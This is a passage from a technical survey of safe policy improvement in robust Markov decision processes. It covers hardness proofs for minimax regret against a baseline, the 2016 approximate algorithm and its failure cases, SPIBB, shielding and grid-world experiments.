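This also limits how hard evaluation can be. If the worst-case regret exceeds a threshold, then the regret at some corner model exceeds it too. The corner's coordinates are fractions with polynomially many digits, and computing both returns in that model only requires solving two systems of linear equations. The corner is therefore a short proof that the regret exceeds the threshold, which puts the problem of deciding whether regret always stays within the threshold in coNP. Together with the hardness result, this makes evaluation coNP-complete for rectangular sets that meet the condition.

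### A loop moves the worst case inside the set

When both policies use an uncertain pair that lies on a loop, the worst model may no longer be a corner. Engelen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 1/2. The only action in the start state leads to state $c$ with probability $x$ and to state $g$ with probability $1-x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1. State $g$ is worth 2. In state $c$, the baseline policy returns to the start, while the other policy stops and gets 0.

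The new policy gets $g$ on its single attempt or nothing, so its return is $\frac12(1-x)\cdot2=1-x$. The baseline's return $v$ includes the possibility of coming back to the start two steps later:

$$v=\tfrac12\left(x\cdot\tfrac12 v+(1-x)\cdot2\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}.$$

The baseline regret is therefore

$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}-(1-x)=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

The regret is 0 when $x=0$, because no one ever reaches $c$, and when $x=1$, because trying again never succeeds. In between, the second attempt has some value. Setting the derivative of the regret to zero gives $x^2-8x+4=0$, whose solution in the range is $x=4-2\sqrt3$, about 0.536. The regret reaches its maximum there, $7-4\sqrt3$, about 0.072.

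The new policy does worse than the baseline in every model except the two corners, where its regret is 0. Someone who checked only the corners would therefore wrongly conclude that the policy is safe.

The fraction comes from the loop. Grand-Clément points out that a policy's return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities, because computing the return involves inverting a matrix that depends on them. The corner argument shows that the fraction causes no difficulty with a single policy, but the difference between two such fractions can rise and then fall.

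### Sums of square roots

The worst model in this example is an irrational number, so it cannot be written exactly as a fraction. Engelen and colleagues use this to prove a further hardness result, based on the square-root-sum problem. The task in that problem is to decide, given whole numbers $b_1,\dots,b_m$ and $k$, whether $\sqrt{b_1}+\dots+\sqrt{b_m}\le k$.

One can answer most such questions immediately with a calculator, but two different sums can be extremely close. For example, $\sqrt5+\sqrt6+\sqrt{18}$ is less than $\sqrt4+\sqrt{12}+\sqrt{12}$ by about 0.000005. With longer lists and larger numbers, the gap can be much smaller, and it is difficult to bound the number of digits needed to compare the sums with certainty.

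To encode $\sqrt b$, Engelen and colleagues build a small process with one shared uncertain transition, which returns to the start with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the process. One policy takes three steps to complete the loop and the other takes two. Their returns have the forms

$$\frac{U}{1-\gamma^3p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{V}{1-\gamma^2p},$$

where the rewards determine the constants $U$ and $V$. If both loops had the same length, the difference would only rise or only fall with $p$, and a corner would be worst. The extra step makes it possible to choose rewards for which the largest difference is $C_b-\sqrt b$, where $C_b$ is a known fraction. At their discount factor of 0.9025, for instance, $C_2$ is about 1.559, so the largest difference for $b=2$ is about 0.145.

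For a list of numbers, the reduction builds one such process per number. The start state leads to each process with equal probability, and scaling up the rewards compensates for this. Since the uncertainty is rectangular, nature optimizes each process separately, and the worst-case regret is the sum of the $C_b$ minus the sum of the square roots. Comparing this regret with a suitable threshold answers the question about the square roots.

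So if evaluation with shared loops had short proofs for its "no" answers, as evaluation without shared loops does, the square-root-sum problem would be in NP. Engelen and colleagues show only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

For an organisation that can accept a small error, this second kind of hardness matters little. A tiny change in the transition probabilities changes both returns only slightly, so a nearby model with fractional probabilities has almost the same regret. In the example with the loop, $x=1/2$ gives a regret of $1/14$, within 0.0005 of the maximum. The hardness that comes from satisfiability is more serious, because the problem stays hard even when errors as large as those discussed above are allowed.

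### What coupling adds

The exact evaluation problem for rectangular sets with loops also has an upper bound on its difficulty. It belongs to the class $\forall\mathbb R$, which contains the problems that can be translated into the form "for all real numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, these polynomial inequalities hold". The equations for state values are polynomial in the values and the transition probabilities, so "the regret is at most $t$ in every model" translates directly. The class contains coNP and is contained in PSPACE. Engelen and colleagues leave open exactly where the rectangular problem lies between the two.

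For coupled sets described by linear inequalities, evaluation is $\forall\mathbb R$-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. The proof builds a process whose return equals a given polynomial. For example, to produce $p-p^2$, the process chooses one of two branches at random. The first continues with probability $p$ and then gives a positive reward. The second gives a negative reward only after continuing through two steps, each with probability $p$. With suitable rewards, the return is $p-p^2$. If the baseline runs this process and the new policy always gets 0, the worst-case regret is the polynomial's maximum, which here is 1/4 at $p=1/2$.

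Only the coupling keeps the three occurrences of $p$ equal. If the uncertainty were rectangular, they would become three independent probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$, and the return would be $p-qr$. The worst case would then be $p=1$ and $q=0$, with a regret of 1. In the coupled case, the worst model can lie in the interior of the uncertainty set, even though the process has no loops.

### When the benchmark is the best policy in each model

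The results so far concern evaluation against a fixed baseline. The main theorems of Engelen and colleagues instead use the best policy for each model as the benchmark, and they are easy to overinterpret.

Evaluating a policy's regret is also hard when the benchmark is the best policy in each model. The proof takes two fixed policies, one of them the reference, and adds a bonus action to every state. This action does whatever the reference does in that state and gives an extra reward, large enough to make the action optimal in every model. The best policy is then the same in every model, and its return exceeds the reference's by a known constant $\Lambda$. A policy's regret against the best policy therefore equals its regret against the reference plus $\Lambda$, so computing the first is as hard as computing the second.

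Synthesis needs another step, because a freely chosen policy would also take the bonus. Engelen and colleagues prevent this by letting nature divert the bonus action to a state with a huge loss. A policy that relies on the bonus now risks this loss, but the benchmark does not, because it is the best policy for the model that nature has already chosen. It takes the bonus only where nature has not diverted the action.

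They use this device to prove that minimizing the worst-case regret against the best policy is coNP-hard and NP-hard for rectangular sets. In the coNP proof, every policy except the consistency policy is too dangerous, so synthesis amounts to evaluating that one policy.

In the NP proof, the synthesized policy chooses a truth value for every variable, and nature checks the copies against this assignment. The reference policy looks for a clause in which every literal is false. If the formula is satisfiable, the synthesized policy can choose a satisfying assignment. The reference policy can then find a false clause only if nature makes some copy contradict the assignment, in which case the check fails. At most one of the two policies accepts, so the regret is at most $\Lambda+1$.

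If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves some clause false. A randomized policy can spread its probability over many assignments, but it must name at least one with probability $2^{-n}$ or more. Nature copies that assignment, and the regret is at least $\Lambda+1+2^{-n}$. (Giving the forbidden actions a large penalty instead of forbidding them reduces the $2^{-n}$ gap by a quarter.) With 20 variables, $2^{-n}$ is about one millionth, so the NP-hardness proof shows little about how hard it is to find approximate answers. The coNP-hardness proof has a larger gap, of order $1/n$.

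If only deterministic policies are allowed and the process has no loops, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP and coNP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is a policy, and the reply is a model together with a better policy for it.

### Finding the best policy against a fixed baseline

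None of these theorems covers the 2016 synthesis problem for rectangular sets. The step with the diverted bonus fails when the benchmark is fixed. If the baseline always takes the bonus, nature's diversion lowers its return and that of any policy that copies it by the same amount. A copy of the baseline has zero regret in every model, so its worst-case regret is zero and the construction does not prove hardness.

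Engelen and colleagues do not state a theorem for this case. But combining their single-action states with the charges from the repaired 2016 proof shows that synthesis against a fixed baseline is also NP-hard for rectangular sets.

The consistency policy is the baseline and receives a reward of +1 for acceptance, while the clause policy receives −1. Every check action, including the one at the start, has a penalty of 3. If an audit ends early or concerns a variable with few copies, the baseline receives the missing penalties at the end, so its total penalty is always $D$. To cancel the discounting, we insert extra states until each state lies at a fixed distance from the start, and multiply every reward at distance $t$ by $\gamma^{-t}$. This is possible because the process has no loops, even under policies that switch between scan and check actions.

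Suppose the formula is satisfiable, and nature copies a satisfying assignment. The baseline returns $1-D$, and for the same reason as in the repaired proof, no run that avoids or mixes in check actions returns more than −1. No policy can therefore improve on the baseline by more than

$$-1-(1-D)=D-2.$$

The clause policy guarantees exactly this much, because its acceptance and the baseline's can lower the improvement from $D$ by at most 2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the clause policy guarantees at least $D-2+1/n$, by the same count. So computing the largest worst-case improvement decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

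The same device as before shows that finding an optimal policy is no easier, even without computing its guarantee. An option to end the process at the start with a reward of $-1+\frac{1}{2n}$ guarantees an improvement of $D-2+\frac{1}{2n}$, which lies between the clause policy's guarantees in the two cases.

### Whether the hard cases are L1 sets

Like the 2016 proof, the 2026 constructions let nature choose any probability between 0 and 1 for one of two next states. This fits the L1 sets of Petrik and colleagues only if we know that no third state can follow. With that knowledge, the hardness results apply.

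It is common to know which transitions are impossible. In the battery-trading problem, the operator knows how charging works and can rule out most transitions in advance. If no transitions were ruled out, nature could send a run from the first literal of a formula straight past the last clause, or back to the start. The proofs do not account for such jumps, so neither paper settles whether evaluation or synthesis is hard for rectangular L1 sets over all next states.

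The constructions also need an error bound of at least 1, which requires having very little data. For the 36-state grid, the sampling bound falls to 1 at about 66 samples of a state-action pair. With more samples, nature could make each bit more likely to be 0 or 1 but could not fix its value, so a single run would no longer be enough to determine it reliably. The constructions therefore don't apply to an organisation with good estimates everywhere, though that does not prove its problem is easy.

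### A short list of possible models

Sometimes the uncertainty set is a list of models, such as one for each of several expert forecasts. Choosing the best policy can still be hard in this case, even though evaluating a given policy is easy. To evaluate it, one can subtract the baseline's return from the policy's return in each model and take the smallest difference.

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for a list of only two models and the ordinary robust objective, which has no baseline. The proof reduces from the set partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In a simple version, each number $w_t$ has a state with two actions. The first action costs $w_t$ in one model and nothing in the other, and the second action swaps these costs. A deterministic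 policy therefore assigns each number to one of the models, and its worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums. This cost can equal half the total only if an equal split exists.

A randomized policy would defeat the simple version by choosing each action with probability 1/2, which always gives half the total in both models. Li therefore adds a second decision after each costly one, with an extra cost of 1 for some combinations. If $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are the probabilities of choosing "left" at the two decisions, the costs in the two models add up to

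$$\sum_t w_t+\sum_t\bigl[\alpha_t\beta_t+(1-\alpha_t)(1-\beta_t)\bigr].$$

The extra term is zero only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0, so any mixing raises the worst-case cost above half the total.

The result extends to the 2016 objective. To show this, we add a separate starting action for the baseline that ends the process at a cost equal to the total. The baseline's return is the same in both models, so maximizing the worst-case improvement means minimizing the worst-case cost. The difficulty here comes entirely from choosing the policy. It also depends on large numbers, since dynamic programming solves the partition problem quickly when the numbers are small.

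Li also shows that improving a policy step by step can fail with two models. In one small example, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0 is better than every policy close to it, but a quite different policy has a cost of −1. A method that makes only small improvements would stop at the first policy and miss the better one, which cannot happen in an ordinary MDP.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* reduces satisfiability with three literals per clause to minimizing worst-case regret against the best policy in each model, for deterministic policies and longer lists of models. A policy with zero regret, meaning one that is optimal in every model, exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Approximation is hard too, because an efficient algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest regret would find a zero-regret policy whenever one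 exists, and so would decide satisfiability.

Coupled sets with infinitely many models can make evaluation hard even without a baseline, as the road-network example in the background section showed. The constraint that links the states makes evaluation hard in that example, as the second policy does in the rectangular proofs.

| Problem | Uncertainty | Complexity | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
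| Evaluate a policy against a fixed baseline | Rectangular, no shared uncertain pair on a loop | coNP-complete (Engelen and colleagues) | Two policies share nature's choices |
| The same | Rectangular, loops allowed | coNP-hard and at least as hard as square-root sums; in $\forall\mathbb R$ | Sharing and repeated visits |
| The same | Coupled, linear constraints | $\forall\mathbb R$-complete | One unknown recurs in several places |
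| Find the best policy against a fixed baseline | Rectangular | NP-hard, by the combined argument above | The best policy is hard to evaluate |
| Minimize regret against the best policy in each model | Rectangular | NP-hard and coNP-hard (Engelen and colleagues) | Evaluation and the choice of policy |
| Maximize worst-case return | Two models | NP-hard (Li) | Choice of policy |
| Minimize regret against the best policy in each model, deterministic policies | List of models | NP-hard (*Optimizing Minimax Regret*) | Choice of policy |

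## Solvable cases and the approximate algorithm

The hardness proofs rely on a baseline whose return is uncertain, on uncertain choices that both policies share, and on many steps over which those choices combine. Removing any one of these makes at least part of the problem tractable. Petrik and colleagues base their approximate algorithm on the case where the baseline's return is certain.

### A baseline with known transitions

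Proposition 7 of the 2016 paper assumes that we know the baseline's own transitions exactly, so $e(x,\pi_B(x))=0$ in every state $x$. All models in $\Xi$ then agree on what happens when the baseline acts, and the baseline has the same return $b$ in each of them. A constant can move outside the minimum and the maximum:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)-b.$$

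The remaining problem is a robust MDP. (The July 2016 version of the paper misprints the outer maximization here as "arg min"; the conference version is correct.) Suilen and Pérez proved that robust MDPs with rectangular L1 uncertainty sets can be solved in polynomial time if the discount factor is a fixed constant. The reduction works for any uncertainty set, but the remaining robust MDP can be hard if the set is coupled, as in the road-network example.

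Rectangular robust MDPs always have a deterministic solution, so randomizing can't help in this case. In the earlier example, where mixing two actions guaranteed an improvement of 1/2, the baseline took the action with the uncertain outcome. The assumptions of Proposition 7 exclude such baselines.

The proof only requires the baseline's return to be constant, which can be true under weaker conditions. For example, a battery operator's baseline of never trading earns 0 however prices move, so maximizing the worst-case improvement over it is the same as maximizing worst-case profit, even though the price transitions are uncertain for every action. It is also enough to know the baseline's transitions in the states it visits, because errors in other states can't affect its return.

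### Two policies with no uncertain choice in common

If the baseline's return is uncertain, we may still be able to evaluate a given policy $\pi$ quickly. Engelen and colleagues say that a policy uses a state-action pair if it can reach the state in some model and takes the action there with positive probability. When the set is rectangular and the two policies use no uncertain pair in common,

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=L(\pi)-H_B,$$

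where, as before, $L(\pi)$ is the lowest return of $\pi$ over the set and $H_B$ is the baseline's highest. The left-hand side is never smaller than the right. To see that they are equal, take the worst model for $\pi$ and the best model for the baseline. Build a third model that copies the transitions of the former at the pairs $\pi$ uses and those of the latter at the pairs the baseline uses. These instructions never conflict, because the policies share only pairs whose transitions are certain. Rectangularity guarantees that the combined model belongs to the set. In this model, $\pi$ gets its lowest return and the baseline gets its highest.

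A linear program computes each of the two returns. For a deterministic $\pi$, the worst-case state values are the largest numbers $v(x)$ that satisfy

$$v(x)\le r(x,\pi(x))+\gamma\sum_y \xi(y|x,\pi(x))\,v(y)\quad\text{for every }\xi\in\Xi.$$

There are infinitely many inequalities, one for each model, but linear programming duality replaces them with a short list at each state. Suilen and Pérez proved that this evaluation takes polynomial time even when the discount factor is part of the input. The connection with parity games therefore concerns only the search for a policy.

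Evaluation is also manageable when the policies share only a few uncertain pairs and none of these lies on a loop. As the previous section explained, some corner of the set is then a worst model, so we can go through every combination of corners at the shared pairs and solve two separate problems for each. With ten shared pairs and two possible next states at each, there are 1,024 combinations. Each further pair doubles that number, so this method becomes impractical when the policies share many pairs.

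Finding the best policy doesn't become easy in the same way, because most candidates share some uncertain actions with the baseline. We could exclude those candidates by deleting the baseline's uncertain actions in the states it reaches, then solve the remaining robust MDP. But the resulting policy would have to beat the baseline's highest possible return, and the baseline would no longer be available as a fallback. In the example with payoffs of ±10, deleting these actions would eliminate the better policy, which takes the same uncertain action as the baseline.

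### One-step decisions

Some decisions have no later steps. A job centre may decide whether to offer training to each applicant, where training one person doesn't change who applies next. Let $x$ stand for an applicant's recorded characteristics, $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the new policy offers training, and $\pi_0(x)$ for the baseline's probability. If $\tau(x)$ is the average gain from training for applicants of type $x$, the new policy's advantage is the average over all applicants of

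$$(\pi(x)-\pi_0(x))\,\tau(x).$$

Suppose we know only that $\tau(x)$ lies between $\tau^-(x)$ and $\tau^+(x)$. More data would usually shrink this interval, but *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where even unlimited data leave it wide. For example, people who took training may have been more motivated than those who didn't, and nobody recorded motivation. The model assumes that the odds that a person took training, given everything relevant, differ by at most a factor of $\Lambda\ge1$ from the odds given the recorded characteristics alone. With $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden influence, and larger values give wider intervals.

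The worst case can be found separately for each type, because $\tau(x)$ can take any value in $[\tau^-(x), \tau^+(x)]$ independently of the other types, and neither policy changes how common a type is. If the new policy trains more people of type $x$ than the baseline does, the worst case is $\tau(x)=\tau^-(x)$. If it trains fewer, the worst case is $\tau(x)=\tau^+(x)$, because the people who are no longer trained then miss the largest benefit. When the interval contains zero in its interior, a change in either direction has a negative worst case, so the best choice is $\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)$. When the whole interval is positive, the best choice is to train everyone of that type, and when it is negative, to train no one. Jin and colleagues prove this rule for any baseline, including randomized ones.

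For example, if the interval runs from −1 to 4, a centre should keep its current policy for such applicants, whether that is to train them or not. If it instead minimized its regret against the best decision, it would train 4/5 of them, chosen at random, whatever its current policy.

Data from the National Job Training Partnership Act study, a large evaluation of a US training programme, show how much the baseline can matter. With "no training" as the baseline and $\Lambda=1$, the method of Jin and colleagues recommends training nearly everyone. From $\Lambda=1.5$ upwards it recommends training almost no one, because the lower end of the interval is below zero for nearly every person. If the baseline were to train everyone, the method would still train each person whose estimated gain at $\Lambda=1$ is positive, because the wider intervals still contain that estimate.

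The separate test compares a policy's lowest return with the baseline's highest. Here $\tau^-(x)$ is the lowest average outcome with training minus the highest without it, so where the baseline doesn't train, the rule applies the separate test to one type at a time. Applied this way, the test isn't too strict, because types that get the same treatment under both policies drop out of the comparison.

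The rule works only when each type can be treated independently. A limited budget, or a requirement that the policy be a short decision tree, links the decisions. In a process with several steps, the decisions are linked even without such constraints, because an action in one state changes how often later states occur. The gain from that action therefore depends on nature's choices in other states, and looking at each state alone doesn't give the exact answer. The 2016 algorithm uses values that include the later steps, and still keeps the baseline's action where the alternatives are too uncertain.

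### The 2016 algorithm

The inputs are the estimated model $\hat P$, the baseline policy $\pi_B$ and the error function $e$. The algorithm first goes through all state-action pairs and defines an altered error function:

$$\tilde e(x,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=\pi_B(x),\\ e(x,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then forms the uncertainty set $\tilde\Xi$ from $\hat P$ and $\tilde e$, and computes

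$$\tilde\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\tilde\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr).$$

The last line returns $\tilde\pi_S$. By Proposition 7, the maximization is a robust MDP, because the baseline's return is $\rho(\pi_B,\hat P)$ throughout the altered set. The algorithm therefore takes about as much computation as the accept-or-reject procedure, but it has no final test.

A state with two possible next states, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 0 (ignoring discounting), illustrates how the algorithm chooses an action. The baseline's action leads to the good state with an estimated probability of 0.5, so the algorithm values it at exactly 5. An alternative leads there with an estimated probability of 0.7, which gives it an estimated value of 7, but the algorithm allows for the true probability being lower by up to half the error bound. The table uses the sampling bound for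 the 36-state grid.

| Samples of the alternative | Error bound | Lowest probability of the good state | Guaranteed value | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (the maximum) | 0 | 0 | Baseline's |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 2.9 | Baseline's |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 5.7 | Alternative |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 6.6 | Alternative |

The switch happens at about 410 samples. The algorithm keeps the baseline's action over a poorly estimated alternative, even one that looks better on average, but it can choose a well-estimated one. It makes this comparison in every state, so the resulting policy can follow the baseline in some states and depart from it in others.

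The plain robust MDP behaves differently because it also penalizes the baseline's action. With 100 samples of each action, it values the baseline's action at 0.9 and the alternative at 2.9, so it switches to the alternative. It produced the poor candidate in the earlier example with two unconnected parts in the same way. In that example, the 2016 algorithm keeps the baseline in the poorly understood part whenever the baseline's estimated value there is above 1, the certain return of the alternative. In that case, it finds the policy that gains 1 in every model.

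Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for setting the baseline's errors to zero. First, the data often come from running the baseline, so there may be enough samples to estimate its transitions well. Second, the same transition probabilities often affect both policies similarly, so errors in them have little effect on the difference in returns. In the example with payoffs of ±10, for instance, the algorithm fixes the uncertain payoff at its estimate, and the new policy's advantage is 1 whatever the estimate is.

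### What happens to the safety proof

The proof that $\pi_S$ is safe requires the uncertainty set to contain the true model. The altered set almost never does, because it contains only models whose baseline transitions exactly equal the estimates. If a transition has a true probability of 1/2, an estimate from 100 samples is exactly 1/2 only about 8% of the time, and the estimates for all of the baseline's transitions would have to be exact. The policy may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

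The state in the table shows that this can matter even with a lot of data. Suppose each action has 1,000 samples. The alternative is worth at least 5.7, and the algorithm switches to it because it calculates a gain of 0.7. But the baseline's action could be worth as much as 6.3, so in the worst case switching loses 0.6. If this were the only decision, optimizing the exact objective would mean keeping the baseline until its action had about 3,200 samples.

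A more serious failure can occur with just two decisions. In the starting state, the baseline's action ends the process with a return of 0, and another action always leads to a second state. The only action there is the baseline's, which wins 10 with an estimated probability of 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. The L1 error bound on these probabilities is 1.2, and there is no discounting.

The algorithm sets the error in the second state to zero. Going there then appears to be worth

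$$0.6\cdot10-0.4\cdot10=2,$$

which is more than 0, so the algorithm goes. With the original error bound, nature can move 0.6 of the probability from winning to losing. The chance of winning then falls to zero, and the policy returns −10. The baseline returns 0 in every model, so the worst-case improvement is −10. Under the exact objective, going with probability $p$ has a worst-case improvement of $-10p$, and the best choice is to stay at 0.

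An error bound of 1.2 corresponds to about a dozen samples in a process this small, and so few samples can easily mislead. Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.4, so that going loses 2 on average. Ten trials would still produce six or more wins about 17% of the time. If the starting state had twenty such actions, each leading to a separate gamble with ten trials, at least one gamble would look this good about 97% of the time. The algorithm would choose the gamble that looked best, as would solving the estimated model directly.

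The algorithm can also miss available improvements. It solves a rectangular robust MDP, for which a standard solver returns a deterministic policy. In the earlier mixing example, suppose the estimated probability of reaching the second state is 0.6. The algorithm then assigns a value of $0.6\cdot3+0.4\cdot1=2.2$ to the uncertain action and 2 to the certain one, so its policy always takes the uncertain action. This policy is safe, but its guaranteed improvement is 0, while an equal mixture guarantees 1/2. Theorem 3 therefore also applies to the algorithm, so no constant bounds the ratio between the best guarantee and the guarantee of the algorithm's policy.

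### Where the baseline never goes

In the failure example, the baseline never visits the second state, so its logs would contain no samples of its action there, however long it ran. The baseline's transitions can be assumed to be well estimated only in the states it visits, but the algorithm sets their errors to zero in every state. A policy that differs from the baseline will often visit other states, where it may rely on estimates with little or no data behind them.

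Collecting more data on the baseline also leaves less data on the alternatives. If a deterministic baseline generated all the data, the data include no other actions. Without outside knowledge, every alternative then has an error bound of 2, and the algorithm is unlikely to leave the baseline. To provide data on alternatives, the behavior policy has to depart from the baseline sometimes. If it does so with probability 5% at each step, for 10,000 customers, a state that a customer can reach only through two departures gets about 25 visitors at most, while states on the baseline's path can get thousands.

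A small change to the algorithm fixes the failure example. The baseline's return doesn't depend on states the baseline never reaches, so the algorithm could keep the original errors in those states and still have a robust MDP to solve. With the error of 1.2 restored in the second state, going there has a worst-case return of −10, so the algorithm stays at 0. This answer is exact because the baseline's return in the example is constant.

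The change doesn't help with states the baseline rarely reaches. Suppose the baseline's first action ends the process with probability 0.9 and leads to the gamble with probability 0.1, while the other action, which the new policy takes, always leads to the gamble. If $v$ is the true value of the gamble, the new policy's advantage is $v-0.1v=0.9v$. The algorithm estimates this advantage at 1.8, but it can be as low as −9. An unknown value cancels out of the difference only to the extent that both policies reach it equally often, with the same discounting, so the paper's second reason holds only under that condition.

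The 2016 paper gives no performance bound for the algorithm, but the lemma behind Theorem 5 leads to one. Let $\tilde\zeta$ be the improvement that the algorithm computes over the altered set. Consider the model that agrees with $\hat P$ on the baseline's actions and with $P^\star$ on all others. If the original error function is valid, this model belongs to the altered set, so $\tilde\pi_S$ gains at least $\tilde\zeta$ in it. Moving from this model to $P^\star$ changes only the transitions of the baseline's actions, by at most $e(x,\pi_B(x))$ in state $x$. Applying the lemma to both returns gives, for a deterministic $\tilde\pi_S$,

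$$\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\ge\tilde\zeta-\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigl(\sum_{x:\,\tilde\pi_S(x)=\pi_B(x)}u^\star_{\tilde\pi_S}(x)\,e(x,\pi_B(x))+\sum_x u^\star_{\pi_B}(x)\,e(x,\pi_B(x))\Bigr).$$

The last sum averages the errors along the baseline's path, and data from the baseline make it small. The other sum covers states where the new policy takes the baseline's action, weighted by how often the new policy visits them, and baseline data may not reduce it. The factor in front is 450 for the 36-state grid, so the inequality is too loose to certify a policy in practice, but it does show which errors can make the algorithm unsafe.

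One can restore a guarantee by testing the output policy before deployment. Computing the policy's exact worst-case improvement over the baseline is hard in general, so the practical choice is the separate test, using the original errors. That test brings back the excessive caution that the joint comparison was meant to avoid.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a different way to fall back on the baseline, called SPIBB. If a state-action pair has fewer samples than a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in that state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the estimated model. For example, suppose the baseline goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3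 and up with 0.2, and only "up" has too few samples. The new policy still goes up with probability 0.2 and puts the other 0.8 on whichever of left and right has the higher estimated value.

The 2016 algorithm uses the estimated transitions of the baseline's actions, however few samples they have, and guards against errors in all other actions. SPIBB uses the estimates for any state-action pair above the threshold, whether or not the baseline would choose that action, and follows the baseline below the threshold. It doesn't optimize against a worst case, so each step takes as little computation as in an ordinary MDP.

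SPIBB also comes with a proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\bigl(\text{gain over the baseline in the estimated model}\bigr),$$

where $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the returns. The result generalizes the 2016 bound for solving the estimated model, which depends on the largest error anywhere. Laroche and colleagues point out that this error would be 2 in all their experiments, which makes the 2016 bound useless there. In theirs, the user controls the error term by choosing $N_\wedge$. A high threshold makes the guarantee stronger but leaves fewer places to improve.

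In practice the guarantee is weak. For the 36-state grid with $\gamma=0.9$, $V_{\max}=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, a threshold of 1,000 samples gives a first term of about 520, although no policy there can lose more than 100. Reducing the term to 5 would take nearly 11 million samples per pair. Users therefore usually set the threshold by hand, at a level where the theorem guarantees little. The rule has good experimental results, but at those thresholds it has no more of a useful guarantee than the 2016 algorithm.

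On the failure example, SPIBB does better if the data come from the baseline, as the method assumes. The baseline never takes the action that leads to the gamble, so that action has no samples and SPIBB copies the baseline. With data from another source, SPIBB could fail in the same way. If the logs contained many uses of that action but only a dozen trials of the gamble, SPIBB would be free to take the action, and would do so because it would estimate the gamble's value at +2.

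The methods also suit different baselines. Petrik and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline, so the error is set to zero for only one action in each state. The obvious extension to a randomized baseline sets the error to zero for every action the baseline might take. If the baseline gives every action some probability, all the errors become zero and the algorithm just solves the estimated model. SPIBB, by contrast, returns a deterministic baseline unchanged if that baseline generated all the data, because the other actions have no samples.

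One could adapt the 2016 algorithm to randomized baselines by adding a combined action that means "follow the baseline". This action would have its own estimated transitions and an error of zero, while the individual actions would keep their errors. Every visit by the baseline to a state would count as a sample of the combined action. The approximation would still be unproven, but it would not reduce to solving the estimated model.

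Laroche and colleagues left the 2016 algorithm out of their experiments for three reasons. First, their baselines used every action, so the algorithm would have amounted to solving the estimated model. Second, they thought it needed too much computation to run often enough to measure its safety. Third, the test it would need for a guarantee always failed in their experiments. The second reason is less convincing than the others, because they did include the plain robust MDP, which is the same kind of problem.

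In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) try to make SPIBB fall back on the baseline less often. They pool samples from state-action pairs known to have the same transition probabilities. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability in 40 places, and each place has 30 samples, pooling gives each place 1,200 samples. More pairs then exceed the threshold, and the original guarantee still holds. They also remove actions that can't be optimal under any transition probabilities. This requires no data, because it only compares one action's best outcome with another's worst.

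A policy that copies the baseline is only as good as the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that SPIBB assumes the baseline is already safe to use, and guarantees only that the new policy is not much worse. They add a separate safety constraint, called a shield. They use the data to compute an interval for each transition probability, then use the intervals to compute the worst-case probability that the process can still reach a target without entering an unsafe state after a given action. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is too low, and SPIBB chooses among the rest. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

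## Experiments, from small tables to learned models

In 2016, Petrik and colleagues tested their approximate algorithm on the website grid and a battery-trading problem, both small enough to write down as tables. Since 2022, other researchers have pursued the same objective with neural networks, on problems far too large for a table.

### The website grid

The 2016 experiments compare up to four ways of computing a policy from the same data.

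| Label in the graphs | Method |
|---|---|
| EXP | Solve the estimated model as if it were exact |
| RWA | Subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each reward, then accept the result or keep the baseline |
| ROB | Solve the robust MDP, then accept the result or keep the baseline |
| RBC | The approximate algorithm, which sets the errors of the baseline's actions to zero |

The rewards in the grid's 12 columns are −1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, 3, 4 and 5, so a customer must pass through a stretch of losses to reach the best columns. Customers start in the first column of the first row, where moves left or right fail 90% of the time. Moving up or down reliably changes the row but puts the customer in a random column. The baseline is the policy that would be optimal if the rows didn't exist, so a policy that takes them into account could improve on it.

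A policy that chose all four actions with equal probability generated the data. The graph shows the mean percentage improvement over the baseline, across 40 runs, for sample sizes from 0 to 3,000. Petrik and colleagues report that RBC was reliably safe and outperformed the other methods by a large margin when there were few samples. EXP could be much worse than the baseline, especially with little data, and RWA was extremely cautious.

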